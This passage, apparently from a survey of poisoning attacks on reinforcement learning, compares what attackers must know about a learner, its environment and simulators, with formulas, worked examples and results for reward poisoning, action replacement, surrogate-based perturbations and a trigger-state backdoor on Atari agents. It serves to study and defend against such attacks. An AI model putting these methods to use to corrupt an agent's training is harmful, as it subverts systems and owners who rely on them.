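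The limit on $\delta_t$ must also be large enough never to constrain the attacker. In the five-state example, the adaptive attack left the agent with a policy other than the attacker's target for an average of 30.4 steps out of 100,000, against 9,430 for the non-adaptive attack. But the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1, which is ten times the penalty for a move, while the non-adaptive attacker could change it by only 0.2. When Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to search for better attacks, the best adaptive one needed only 13 steps at a limit of 1. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Raising the limit improved the non-adaptive attacks only slightly, so the difference in limits doesn't explain the whole gap.

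Both attackers know the MDP and the agent's parameters, including its initial Q-table, and both can watch every step. The non-adaptive attacker could therefore calculate the current Q-table, so the comparison measures the benefit of using that information rather than the benefit of having access to it.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) uses "adaptive" in a different sense. An adaptive attacker in this paper can use the agent's past interactions when it chooses a new reward, while a non-adaptive attacker responds only to the latest step. Neither attacker takes the agent's weights as input. The paper studies agents that learn a new task without changing their weights. Each agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and picks each action after reading a record of its earlier actions and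 rewards. Altering the rewards corrupts that record, so reward poisoning still works after training has ended.

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested both attackers on bandits, simple tasks with no changing state. Each of five actions had its own average reward, and the attacker could replace the reward on 40% of 500 steps. The table gives each agent's regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action, against attackers trained against the same kind of agent.

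| Agent | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 94.3 | 104.2 |

The confidence intervals overlap for Thompson sampling, so the adaptive attacker had no clear advantage against it. The adaptive attacker did have a large advantage against the transformer prepared for a simpler opponent. This helps an attacker who knows how the victim was defended, which is another fact about the learner.

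### When a substitute learner fails

An attacker hardly needs to know which learner it faces if attacks designed on one learner work on most others, and the bandit experiments suggest that they do. Thompson sampling had a regret of 8.7 without an attack and 94.3 under a non-adaptive attack trained on Thompson sampling. Under attacks trained on five other learners, its regret was between 89.6 and 106.3.

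This makes sense because each of these attacks consists of just five numbers, one to add to the reward of each action. If the numbers make a poor action look good, they will mislead any learner that relies on its average rewards.

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, attacked in a way that depends much more on the individual learner. They wanted PPO agents to play Atari games normally but take a chosen wrong action in one target state. Their attacker leaves the rewards alone and makes small changes to some of the screen images that the agent trains on. It picks changes that minimize

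$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

The first gradient gives the change that training on the altered images will make to the agent's weights. The second gives the change that would make the agent choose the wrong action. When the two gradients point the same way, the agent learns the wrong action through ordinary training. Both gradients depend on the current weights, so the attacker has to read them throughout training.

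With that access, Foley and colleagues altered a quarter of the training images from the submarine game Seaquest, changing each color value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The probability that agents moved left in the target state rose from 0.1% with normal training to 77%. With a limit of 8, it rose to 93%. The agents' average score fell from about 1,700 to about 1,130 with the smaller changes and to about 950 with the larger ones.

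The attack failed when Foley and colleagues calculated the image changes on a separate agent. They altered every training image in Breakout, with changes limited to 8, and tried to induce each of the game's four actions. The victim chose the intended action with a probability of 0% in all four cases.

Foley and colleagues suggest that the two agents may have been at different stages of training and probably started from different random weights. They trained their agents with PPO, so the attacker probably lacked knowledge of the victim's internal state rather than its algorithm family. These were initial experiments on one game, but they show that a similar learner is not always an adequate substitute for the victim. The paper proposes designing the changes on many agents at once as a possible fix.

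VA2C-P's black-box attacker had an easier task because it trained its imitation on the victim's own experience and could succeed by doing general damage, without having to make the victim take a specific action in a specific state.

Even an accurate surrogate can't predict all of the victim's actions. *Learning to Attack* (2026) analyzes an attacker who alters what a bandit learner observes and uses a surrogate to plan each change. The paper distinguishes failures where the surrogate disagrees with the victim's real policy from failures where the victim tries a different action because it is still uncertain about that action's value. Some learners explore by adding a bonus to the estimated value of uncertain actions. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the bonus can't tell how far to lower an action's apparent value to stop the learner from trying it.

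### Why the attacker must assume something

Some papers describe attacks that need no knowledge of the learner at all. For reward poisoning, that can't be literally true if the attack comes with a guarantee of success:

1. The attacker can change only the rewards that the learner receives.
2. Some possible learners ignore rewards. One might always move up, for example, or choose every move at random.
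3. Such a learner behaves in the same way whatever the attacker does.
4. The attacker therefore can't make it follow a target policy that it wouldn't have followed anyway.
5. It follows that no guarantee for a reward-poisoning attack can cover every learner.

Even after watching the learner, the attacker has to assume that its future behavior will resemble its past behavior, because a learner might respond to rewards in the usual way for a million steps and then stop responding. An attacker can still try an attack without assumptions and see whether it works. The argument proves little about practical risk, since nobody would deploy a learner that ignores its rewards. In practice, it matters more whether a guarantee also excludes learners that people use.

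Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe their attacker as "oblivious to the learning agent". The attacker subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy:

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d(a, \pi^{\dagger}(s))$$

$d$ measures the distance between the agent's action and the target action, from 0 to 1. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the learner is DQN or PPO, but Xu and Singh assume that the learner is efficient, meaning that in a suitable environment it will, with high probability, choose actions close to the best ones for most of its training. They also assume that the poisoned environment is suitable. If the penalty makes the target policy the best one available, an efficient learner will find it.

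Xu and Singh call this an "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive by Zhang and colleagues' definition because the penalty for a given action in a given state never changes. Xu and Singh chose a fixed penalty because assumptions about how well a learner performs usually apply to an environment that stays the same.

The attack worked on several deep learners, though not equally well. For a DQN variant playing Acrobot with a randomly generated target policy, the share of actions that differed from the target fell from 68% to 2%. For a simulated walking robot trained with the algorithm SAC, with an expert policy as the target, the average distance from the target fell only from 0.54 to 0.30.

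Xu and Singh also compared their attack with white-box VA2C-P on a PPO agent in a simulated swimming task. The two were about equally effective, but Xu and Singh's simpler attack ran about 50 times faster. The target policies in this test always chose the same action, and the attacker could poison every iteration, so VA2C-P gained nothing from its method of choosing when to attack. Even so, the result suggests that a copy of the learner's weights helps an attacker little when a simple penalty is enough to make the target policy attractive.

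### What the no-regret assumption covers

In theoretical work, the usual assumption is that the learner is no-regret. If $V^*$ is the expected total reward of the best policy in an episode and $V^{\pi_t}$ is that of the policy the learner uses in episode $t$, the regret after $T$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{*} - V^{\pi_t}\right)$$

A no-regret learner may keep losing reward forever, but its average loss per episode must approach zero, so the number of serious mistakes grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A learner that makes $10\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ steps is wrong 10% of the time over 10,000 steps and 1% over a million.

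An attacker can turn this efficiency against the learner. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on it for their attack U2, which also starts without knowledge of the environment. The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowers the rewards for other actions until the target policy is best by a clear margin. Every departure from the target policy is now a mistake from the learner's point of view, so the learner's own guarantee limits how often it departs. The attacker pays only for those departures, and its average cost per step is at most

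$$\left(\|\Delta\|_\infty + \lambda\right)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

where $\|\Delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to a reward, $\lambda$ is a penalty for each step on which the learner disobeys, and $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ is the maximum number of mistakes, which holds with high probability. If the largest change is 0.5 and the penalty is 1, the learner in the example above costs the attacker at most 0.15 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.015 over a million. A better learner is cheaper to attack.

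Even under this assumption, Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, hyperparameters or internal state, or even the function $\text{SubOpt}$. The algorithms they give as examples, such as UCRL2 and UCBVI, work in quite different ways.

Requiring the learner's regret to grow more slowly than time excludes some common learners. Zhang and colleagues' Q-learner always explores on 10% of steps. With two actions, it makes the wrong move on at least 5% of steps however much it has learned, so its regret grows in proportion to time. An attacker can still change which move it prefers, but the attack cost per step never falls to zero. The algorithms Rakhsha and colleagues name have guarantees for environments with finitely many states. PPO and DQN generally have no such guarantee when they train large neural networks, so an attacker targeting them relies on experience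 rather than a theorem.

A learner may also have good reason to distrust some rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained transformers against attackers on many similar tasks, so the transformers could discount rewards that didn't fit. Under an attack that gave Thompson sampling a regret of 106.3, the best-defended transformer had a regret of 24.2. A learner with a no-regret guarantee for all environments would eventually have to accept even an implausible reward function, but a learner with strong expectations need not.

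Relying on the guarantee also limits the attacker, because it usually applies to a fixed environment. An attacker who changes the rewards in response to the learner's current state can no longer count on it. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack needed a separate proof based on the details of Q-learning. In the examples here, an attacker who knows the learner in detail can steer it quickly, while one who assumes only that the learner is efficient has to wait.

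The no-regret class remains standard in 2026. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* calls an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper proves that some environments are not attackable. One no-regret learner that resists is enough for the proof, and the paper uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defenses.

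The result therefore doesn't rule out an attack that needs little tampering against some other no-regret learner in the same environment. Knowing the victim's algorithm could be most valuable there, because no single attack works on every no-regret learner. But the attacker must first determine whether it is in such an environment, and the paper's test requires knowing the environment's rewards and dynamics.

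## Knowledge of the environment's dynamics

In much poisoning research, an attacker counts as white-box if it knows the MDP, even if it knows nothing about the learner. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, and calls this assumption standard. The attacker doesn't know the agent's algorithm or internal parameters. The 2021 paper on U2 nevertheless uses this attack as its white-box baseline.

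The white-box attacker in Sun and colleagues' VA2C-P experiments has a copy of the learner's weights but doesn't know the dynamics. Two white-box attackers can therefore have almost no knowledge in common. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) defines the term broadly enough to cover both, since its white-box attacker may know the MDP, the agent's algorithm, the agent's earlier policies, or all of these. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses a clearer term, "dynamics-agnostic", for settings where the attacker has to learn from interaction.

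An attacker who changes only rewards still benefits from knowing the dynamics. An agent may accept a low reward now to reach a state with higher rewards later, so the attacker has to outweigh those later rewards too. The size of those rewards depends on which states each action leads to.

### The attack on a known MDP

The attacker wants the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ to be the best policy in the poisoned environment by some margin $\varepsilon$. Checking it against every other policy quickly becomes impractical. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ others. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are 20 in this example.

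Suppose the agent follows the target policy except in state $s$, where it takes action $a$. Let $Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking $a$ once and following the target policy afterwards, and $V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s)$ the total from following the target policy throughout. If $Q - V$ is positive, the agent gains by departing from the target, and the attacker has to remove that gain. The smallest sufficient change is

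$$\Delta^{*}(s,a) = \left[\,Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a) - V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s,a)}\,\right]^{+}$$

where $[x]^{+}$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the agent would spend in $s$ if it always took $a$ there. A change in a rarely visited state has little effect on the agent's overall score, so the margin has to be larger there. The attacker subtracts $\Delta^{*}(s,a)$ from the reward each time the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Nothing in the formula refers to the learner, but $Q$, $V$ and $\mu$ all depend on the dynamics.

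The formula gives the smallest change for an attacker who leaves the rewards for target actions alone. Also altering those rewards can allow smaller changes, but the attacker must then keep altering rewards after the agent has learned the target policy. In an experiment with four states, averaged over 20 runs, Rakhsha and colleagues found that the total change made by such attacks grew in proportion to time. When the attacker left the rewards for target actions alone, the average change per step fell towards zero.

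### A two-state example

The 2020 conference paper covers agents that maximize their average reward. An extended version, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, adds discounted rewards, so we can work out the attack for a small environment with states X and Y and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent is equally likely to start in either state.

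- In X, the action "safe" pays 0.5 and the agent stays in X.
- In X, the action "risky" pays 0.2. The agent moves to Y with probability $p$ and otherwise stays in X.
- Y pays 1 on every step, and the agent never leaves.

The attacker wants the agent to choose "safe". Under that policy, X is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ and Y is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Taking "risky" once and "safe" afterwards is worth

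$$Q(X,\text{risky}) = 0.2 + 0.9\left[10p + 5(1-p)\right] = 4.7 + 4.5p$$

The attacker therefore has to cut the reward for "risky" by $4.5p - 0.3$ plus a margin, which in this environment is $\varepsilon(2 + 18p)$. The table shows the cut for attackers who know everything except $p$, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the last column.

| What the attacker knows about $p$ | Value of $p$ it must allow for | Cut before the margin | Cut with the margin |
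|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.188 |
| It lies between 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.422 |
| Nothing | 1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Knowledge of the dynamics is a matter of degree. All three attackers can make "safe" the best choice, but the one who knows nothing about $p$ changes the reward by more than 20 times as much as the one who knows it exactly. When $p$ is 0.1, the attacker could also succeed by raising the reward for "safe" by about 0.08, roughly half of 0.15, but would have to add it on every step the agent spends in X.

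Xu and Singh's attacker has to guess how large a penalty will make the target policy the best one. In the example, if $p$ is 0.1 and the attacker chooses a penalty of 0.1, "risky" remains the better choice and an efficient learner will find it.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) studies an attacker with partial knowledge of this kind. The paper defines black-box as not knowing the dynamics, but its attacker knows which next states are possible after each action. In the example, the attacker would know that "risky" can lead to Y but not how often, so it would still have to allow for a cut of nearly 4.2. If "risky" could never lead to Y, the attacker would know that no cut was needed.

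The attacker estimates everything else from samples while the victim trains, and it alters both rewards and next states. In a maze, it made a Q-learning agent take a route through penalty squares. The result is an average over five runs, and the paper has no proof that the method converges. The experiment also gave the attacker one sample of every action in every state in each round. A real agent soon stops trying actions that seem bad, so the attacker gets few samples of them.

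### Learning the dynamics at earlier victims' expense

U2, a 2021 attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, solves this problem by making the first learners it attacks explore the environment. It targets $L$ learners that train one after another in the same environment, as virtual assistants or self-driving systems might.

1. The attacker replaces every reward an early learner receives with a coin flip, which pays 0 or 1 with equal probability.
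2. It records the real rewards and the next states, and counts how often each action in each state led to each outcome.
3. After each learner, it builds a confidence set, which contains every MDP that fits the records closely enough. The allowed error for an action tried $N$ times shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.
4. It stops exploring once its remaining uncertainty would add at most $m$ to any reward change.
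5. It attacks all the remaining learners with changes large enough for every MDP in the confidence set.

Coin flips make all actions equally good on average, but the learner starts without that information. To reliably find a nearly optimal policy, it has to try each action often enough to rule out that the action is slightly better than the others. A learner that rarely tried "risky" would also rarely try it in an environment where "risky" gave slightly more reward, and would miss the best policy there. The proof uses this argument to derive a minimum number of tries for each action.

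To choose the final changes, the attacker puts the least favorable values from the confidence set into the known-MDP formula:

$$\hat{\Delta}(s,a) = \left[\,Q_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s,a)}\,\right]^{+}$$

In the two-state example, an attacker who has narrowed $p$ to between 0.05 and 0.15 uses 0.375 before the margin. Narrowing it to between 0.09 and 0.11 would reduce this to 0.195 but take about 25 times as many observations.

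With high probability, the average cost per step across all learners is at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C_{\text{explore}} + \left(\|\Delta^{*}\|_\infty + \lambda + m\right)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

The first term is the share of learners used for exploration, at most $k_0$ out of $L$, multiplied by the largest cost of an exploration step, $C_{\text{explore}}$. The second term is the white-box bound with $m$ added to the cost of each mistake. As before, $\lambda$ is the penalty for a step on which the learner disobeys, and $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ is the maximum number of mistakes in $T$ steps.

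In the earlier example, where the learner makes mistakes on 1% of its steps, the white-box bound is 0.015 per step. If $m$ is 0.1 and U2 uses 50 of 1,000 learners for exploration, at a cost of 3 per step, its bound is 0.166, of which 0.15 comes from exploration. The number of exploring learners grows only with the logarithm of $L$, so with 100,000 learners it might be about 80, and the bound would fall to about 0.018. Rakhsha and colleagues' claim that U2's cost is "not much worse" than the white-box attack's therefore holds only when exploration is spread over many learners.

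The algorithm's inputs include the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the starting distribution and a limit on how noisy the rewards are, even though the paper describes the attacker as having no prior knowledge of the environment. The guarantee also requires that the number of states be finite and that the agent have some chance of visiting every state under any policy. Finally, it limits each learner's chance of failing to find a nearly optimal policy, which must be below 1 in 3,200 in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions.

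U2's stopping rule is also very cautious. In the two-state example, with 1,000 learners, $m = 0.1$, an allowed failure rate of 5% and the lowest noise level the paper considers, the attacker would explore until it had seen each action in each state more than a billion times. If it already knew everything except $p$, about 700 tries of "risky" would usually bring it within 0.1 of the white-box change. The theorem shows that an attacker can learn what it needs, but a practical attacker would probably use far less data than the theorem requires.

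### Overpaying instead of learning the dynamics

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give an attack that never learns the transition probabilities. Their attacker estimates only the average reward for each action and otherwise assumes the worst. When the agent takes a non-target action at step $h$ of an episode with $H$ steps, the attacker reports the reward

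$$r_{\text{low}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - \varepsilon - (H-h)\left(r_{\max} - r_{\min}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{low}}$ is a cautious estimate of the target action's reward, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average rewards still plausible anywhere in the environment. The penalty is large enough even if the non-target action leads to the best rewards for the rest of the episode and the target action leads to the worst. An attacker who cuts the reward for "risky" by 4.2 makes the same kind of allowance.

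This attack works on a single learner, whereas U2 needs a series of them. For a learner whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, the total change to the rewards also grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. According to Rangi and colleagues, not knowing the MDP increases this total by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log T}$.

That comparison omits the size of each change. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 100 steps remain, the reported reward is about −100. An owner who looked at the training data would notice it immediately. The attack also requires a learner that accepts rewards of any size, but many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range.

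### Replacing actions

An attacker may be able to change an agent's actions before they reach the environment but not alter its rewards directly. Liu and Lai give the example of someone who alters the brake signal in a self-driving car. The agent doesn't detect the change, so it attributes the result to the action it chose. The attacker incurs a penalty for each action it replaces.

An attacker that knows the MDP can compute the worst action in each state, the one with the lowest $Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)$, where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the target policy. The attacker leaves target actions unchanged and replaces every other action with the worst one. All non-target actions then look equally bad to the agent, so it learns to follow the target policy.

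This can't work if the target action is already the worst. When $p$ is 0.1 in the two-state example, "safe" is worth 5 and "risky" is worth 5.15, so the attacker has nothing worse than "safe" to substitute. If X had a third action, "wait", that paid nothing and left the agent in X, it would be worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The attacker could then replace "risky" with "wait", making "safe" look best. Liu and Lai therefore assume that in every state and at every step, at least one action is worse than the target action. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in value between the target action and the worst action, across all states and steps.

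In the black-box attack, LCB-H, the attacker has to discover which action is worst. When the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker usually substitutes the target action. With probability $1/H$, it instead substitutes the action with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty. An action can have a low bound because it has performed badly or because the attacker has rarely tried it, so this rule lets the attacker explore while attacking.

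The probability of $1/H$ is low enough to keep the estimates usable. To judge an action, the attacker needs to see what happens when all later actions in the episode match the target policy. With 10 steps per episode, even if the agent never chose a target action itself, the attacker's substitutions would produce nine target actions in a row with probability $0.9^{9}$, or about 39%. LCB-H discards sequences that deviate from the target policy and increases the weight of the rest by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7.

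If the learner's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}$, the expected number of replaced actions in the white-box attack is at most $\mathcal{R}/\Delta_{\min}$. For LCB-H, the bound is

$$\frac{H\left(\mathcal{R} + 2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/q)\,\mathcal{R}}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}} + \frac{307\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|H^4 \log(2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T/q)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and the bound can fail with probability at most $4q$. The factor of $H$ at the front appears because LCB-H uses the apparent worst action only $1/H$ of the time. The last term is the cost of finding that action, and it grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

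Liu and Lai tested LCB-H against three learners in an environment with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. Over a billion episodes, its attack cost grew roughly with the logarithm of time and nearly matched that of a white-box attack, but that attack also used the worst action only a tenth of the time. A white-box attacker has no reason to limit itself this way, and using the worst action every time would reduce its bound to a tenth, so the experiment probably understates the advantage of knowing the MDP.

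The experiment also shows that the theoretical bound is loose. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and only the immediate reward matters on the last step of an episode, so $\Delta_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.6. The last term of the bound is then nearly 12 billion replaced actions, which is more than the 10 billion steps in the experiment.

### When knowledge changes what is possible

So far, an attacker who doesn't know the dynamics has mostly been able to succeed by making larger changes. A limit on the total change can make the attack fail. Suppose the agent tries "risky" 500 times before settling on "safe", and the attacker can change rewards by a total of 100. An attacker who knows that $p$ is 0.1 needs a total of 94, including the margin, while one who knows only that $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.15 needs 211. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a larger penalty could make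 the agent stop trying "risky" sooner.

A limit on the size of each reward has a different effect. If all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can cut the reward for "risky" by at most 0.2. Ignoring the margin, this is enough only if $p$ is below 1/9. An attacker who doesn't know $p$ can report a reward of 0 every time the agent takes "risky", which is the most any attacker could do without altering the reward for "safe". An attacker who knew $p$ could tell whether the attack was worth trying, and could perhaps make smaller changes to the rewards, but wouldn't succeed in any more cases.

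Rangi and colleagues use a similar example to prove that even an attacker who knows the whole MDP cannot achieve some targets. The environment has two states, A and B, and each episode lasts two steps. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, while "switch" gives 1 in either state and moves the agent to the other one. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, which gives a total reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 starting from A. Even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to 0, an agent that switches once and then stays gets 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is more than it gets by always staying.

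The proof assumes that the attacker does not change the rewards for target actions. Raising the reward for staying in A to just above 0.3 would solve the problem, but the attacker would then have to change the reward on every visit to A. The example rules out only attacks whose average change to the rewards falls towards zero.

Replacing actions alone doesn't work in this environment either, because staying is the worst action available in A. An attacker who controls both rewards and actions can succeed easily. Whenever the agent tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0, so switching leads to the same next state as staying but earns a lower reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that this combination works for any target policy, without any knowledge of the MDP, as long as every action has a mean reward above 0. An attacker who controls only rewards or only actions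 can fail even with complete knowledge of the MDP.

Knowing the MDP can also widen the range of learners that an attack is guaranteed to work on. A white-box attacker can keep its changes fixed, as an ordinary no-regret guarantee requires. LCB-H changes its substitutions as it learns, so Liu and Lai need the stronger assumption that the learner keeps up with the best policy as it changes from episode to episode. U2 avoids this assumption by giving each learner either coin flips throughout or the same reward changes throughout.

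### Environments that resist poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?*, from April 2026, gives a test for whether a reward attack can succeed with little change to the rewards. The test applies to linear MDPs, in which a list of $d$ numbers called features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each action in each state. The average reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An MDP with finitely many states and actions is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

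Shared features can prevent an attack. Suppose an episode has one step and each action's reward is its single feature times a weight $\theta$. The target action has a feature of 0.4 and a reward of 0.2, so $\theta$ is 0.5. Another action has a feature of 0.8 and a reward of 0.4. If the attacker leaves the target's reward alone, $\theta$ stays at 0.5 and the other action still looks better. The attacker could report a lower reward for the other action, but then no single weight would fit all the data. If the other action had a second feature that no other action shared, the attacker could lower its reward without affecting the target's.

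The test looks for poisoned weights $\theta_h^{\dagger}$ that make the gap $\varepsilon$ between the target action and its closest rival as large as possible:

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}} \varepsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) + \varepsilon$$

The inequality must hold for every non-target action in every state that the target policy visits. The poisoned weights must leave the rewards for target actions in those states unchanged, and the size of the weights is limited. The environment is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^{*}$ is positive. In Rangi and colleagues' example with states A and B, $\varepsilon^{*}$ is −0.1, the 0.5 from staying minus the 0.6 from switching once.

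The paper tried the test on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. These aren't linear MDPs, so a neural network first learned a linear approximation of each task. The approximation varied between training runs, so the test classified the same task as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. For each task, the experiment used 100 approximations of each kind. Judged by what the victim learned, attacks succeeded on 97–100% of the approximations classified as vulnerable and failed on 88–93% of those classified as robust.

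These results support using the test to predict attack success for a given approximation. They are weaker evidence about the tasks themselves, since a task can't be both vulnerable and robust to the same attack. The paper claims in its conclusion that the test predicts success in the original environments, but warns in its theory section that the guarantee may not carry over to them.

The paper's black-box attacker knows the features but has to estimate the rewards and dynamics while it attacks. For a learner whose mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, the amount of tampering grows at about the same rate for the white-box attacker and at roughly $T^{3/4}$ for the black-box attacker. Over 100 million episodes, ignoring constant factors, that gives 10,000 for the white-box attacker and a million for the black-box attacker. The black-box guarantee also covers a narrower class of learners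 and assumes that the attacker's preparatory stage succeeds.

A negative result tells the white-box attacker more than it tells the black-box attacker. If $\varepsilon^{*}$ is zero or negative, the white-box attacker knows that no attack can work on every no-regret learner with only limited tampering. If the black-box procedure returns "non-attackable", this means, according to the paper, only that its own two-stage attack couldn't be shown to work with the data available. Another attack might still succeed, so an attacker who doesn't know the dynamics can't tell a robust environment from one it hasn't explored enough.

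## Access to a simulator

How thoroughly an attacker can explore an environment depends on how it gets its samples. Someone with a copy of a game can try the same move a million times overnight, while someone experimenting on a bank's trading system may get only a few tries before the bank notices. An attacker can have four grades of access to an environment:

- the explicit dynamics, meaning the probability of every next state after every action in every state
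- a settable sampler, which the attacker can put into any state to see the result of any action
- an episode simulator, which always starts at the beginning and runs forward
- the live environment, where every trial costs money or risks detection

Only an attacker with the explicit dynamics knows the transition probabilities. The others can only sample from them.

Theorists call the settable sampler a generative model. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it, each query names a state $s$ and an action $a$, and returns one independent draw of the next state:

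$$s' \sim \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s, a)$$

An attacker who knows the transition probabilities can use a random number generator to build a sampler that can be set to any state and draws the next one. The attacker can then simulate a whole episode by feeding each sampled state back in as the next query, provided they know how episodes begin. Simulated episodes can replace trials in the live environment only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

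Many real simulators fall between a settable sampler and an episode simulator. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, define a local simulator as one that can return to any state it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that this is easier to provide because most simulators can save their current state and reload it later, while the user of a large environment may not know which states are possible and so can't ask for one.

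An attacker who wants to test 1,000 actions at a moment 2,000 steps into a game needs about 3,000 steps if the simulator can save and restore that moment. Restarting from the beginning for each action takes about 2 million steps, and if the game has any randomness, the attacker may never reach the same moment again.

Reloading states helps some learning methods more than others. Earlier work proved that it makes learning feasible for some methods that estimate values. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a method that only searches a given set of policies can still need an impractically large number of samples in the worst case.

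### From samples back to probabilities

To estimate the dynamics from a sampler, an attacker can try an action $N$ times in a state and count the results:

$$\hat{\mathcal{P}}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{number of times } s' \text{ came next}}{N}$$

If the true probability is $p$, the typical error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. In the earlier two-state example, the action "risky" led to state Y with probability 0.1, and the poisoning attacker had to cut that action's reward by $4.5p - 0.3 = 0.15$ plus a margin. With 100 samples, the typical error in $p$ is 0.03, which changes the calculated cut by 0.135, almost as much as the cut itself. With 10,000 samples, the error in the cut falls to 0.0135.

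Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a robot's arm, an attacker who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the break. More samples reduce the error but can't eliminate it, unless the attacker already knows that the environment has no randomness.

Fortunately for the attacker, it may not need accurate probabilities. Chen and colleagues analyze how many samples it takes to estimate the value of every state under a fixed policy to within $\varepsilon$. With $S$ states, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a settable sampler, the total is roughly

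$$\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

if we ignore constants and logarithms. An environment with 1,000 states has about a million transition probabilities under that policy, but the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of states. Good value estimates can therefore take up to 1,000 times fewer samples than learning the probabilities would. This is possible because errors in the individual probabilities partly cancel when the attacker averages over next states.

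The reward-poisoning attack on a known MDP depends largely on the values of states and actions under the target policy. An attacker with a good sampler could therefore calculate much of the attack well before it had an accurate model of the dynamics.

### Training a surrogate on the same task

A test-time attacker with a simulator can train a surrogate on the victim's task and calculate each perturbation on the surrogate, for example with FGSM. It doesn't need to estimate any probabilities or query the victim. Huang and colleagues tested two such attackers and called both black-box. Both have the training environment but not the victim's weights. One knows the network architecture, the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, but not the victim's random initial weights. The other doesn't know the algorithm or hyperparameters either.

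Huang and colleagues used the same four Atari games and trained policies as in their white-box attacks. They represented the better-informed attacker by calculating each perturbation on one of the best policies and using it against another trained by the same algorithm. For the less-informed attacker, the two policies came from different algorithms. They tried every available pairing, but A3C produced only one good enough policy for Seaquest, so that game had no attack between two A3C policies.

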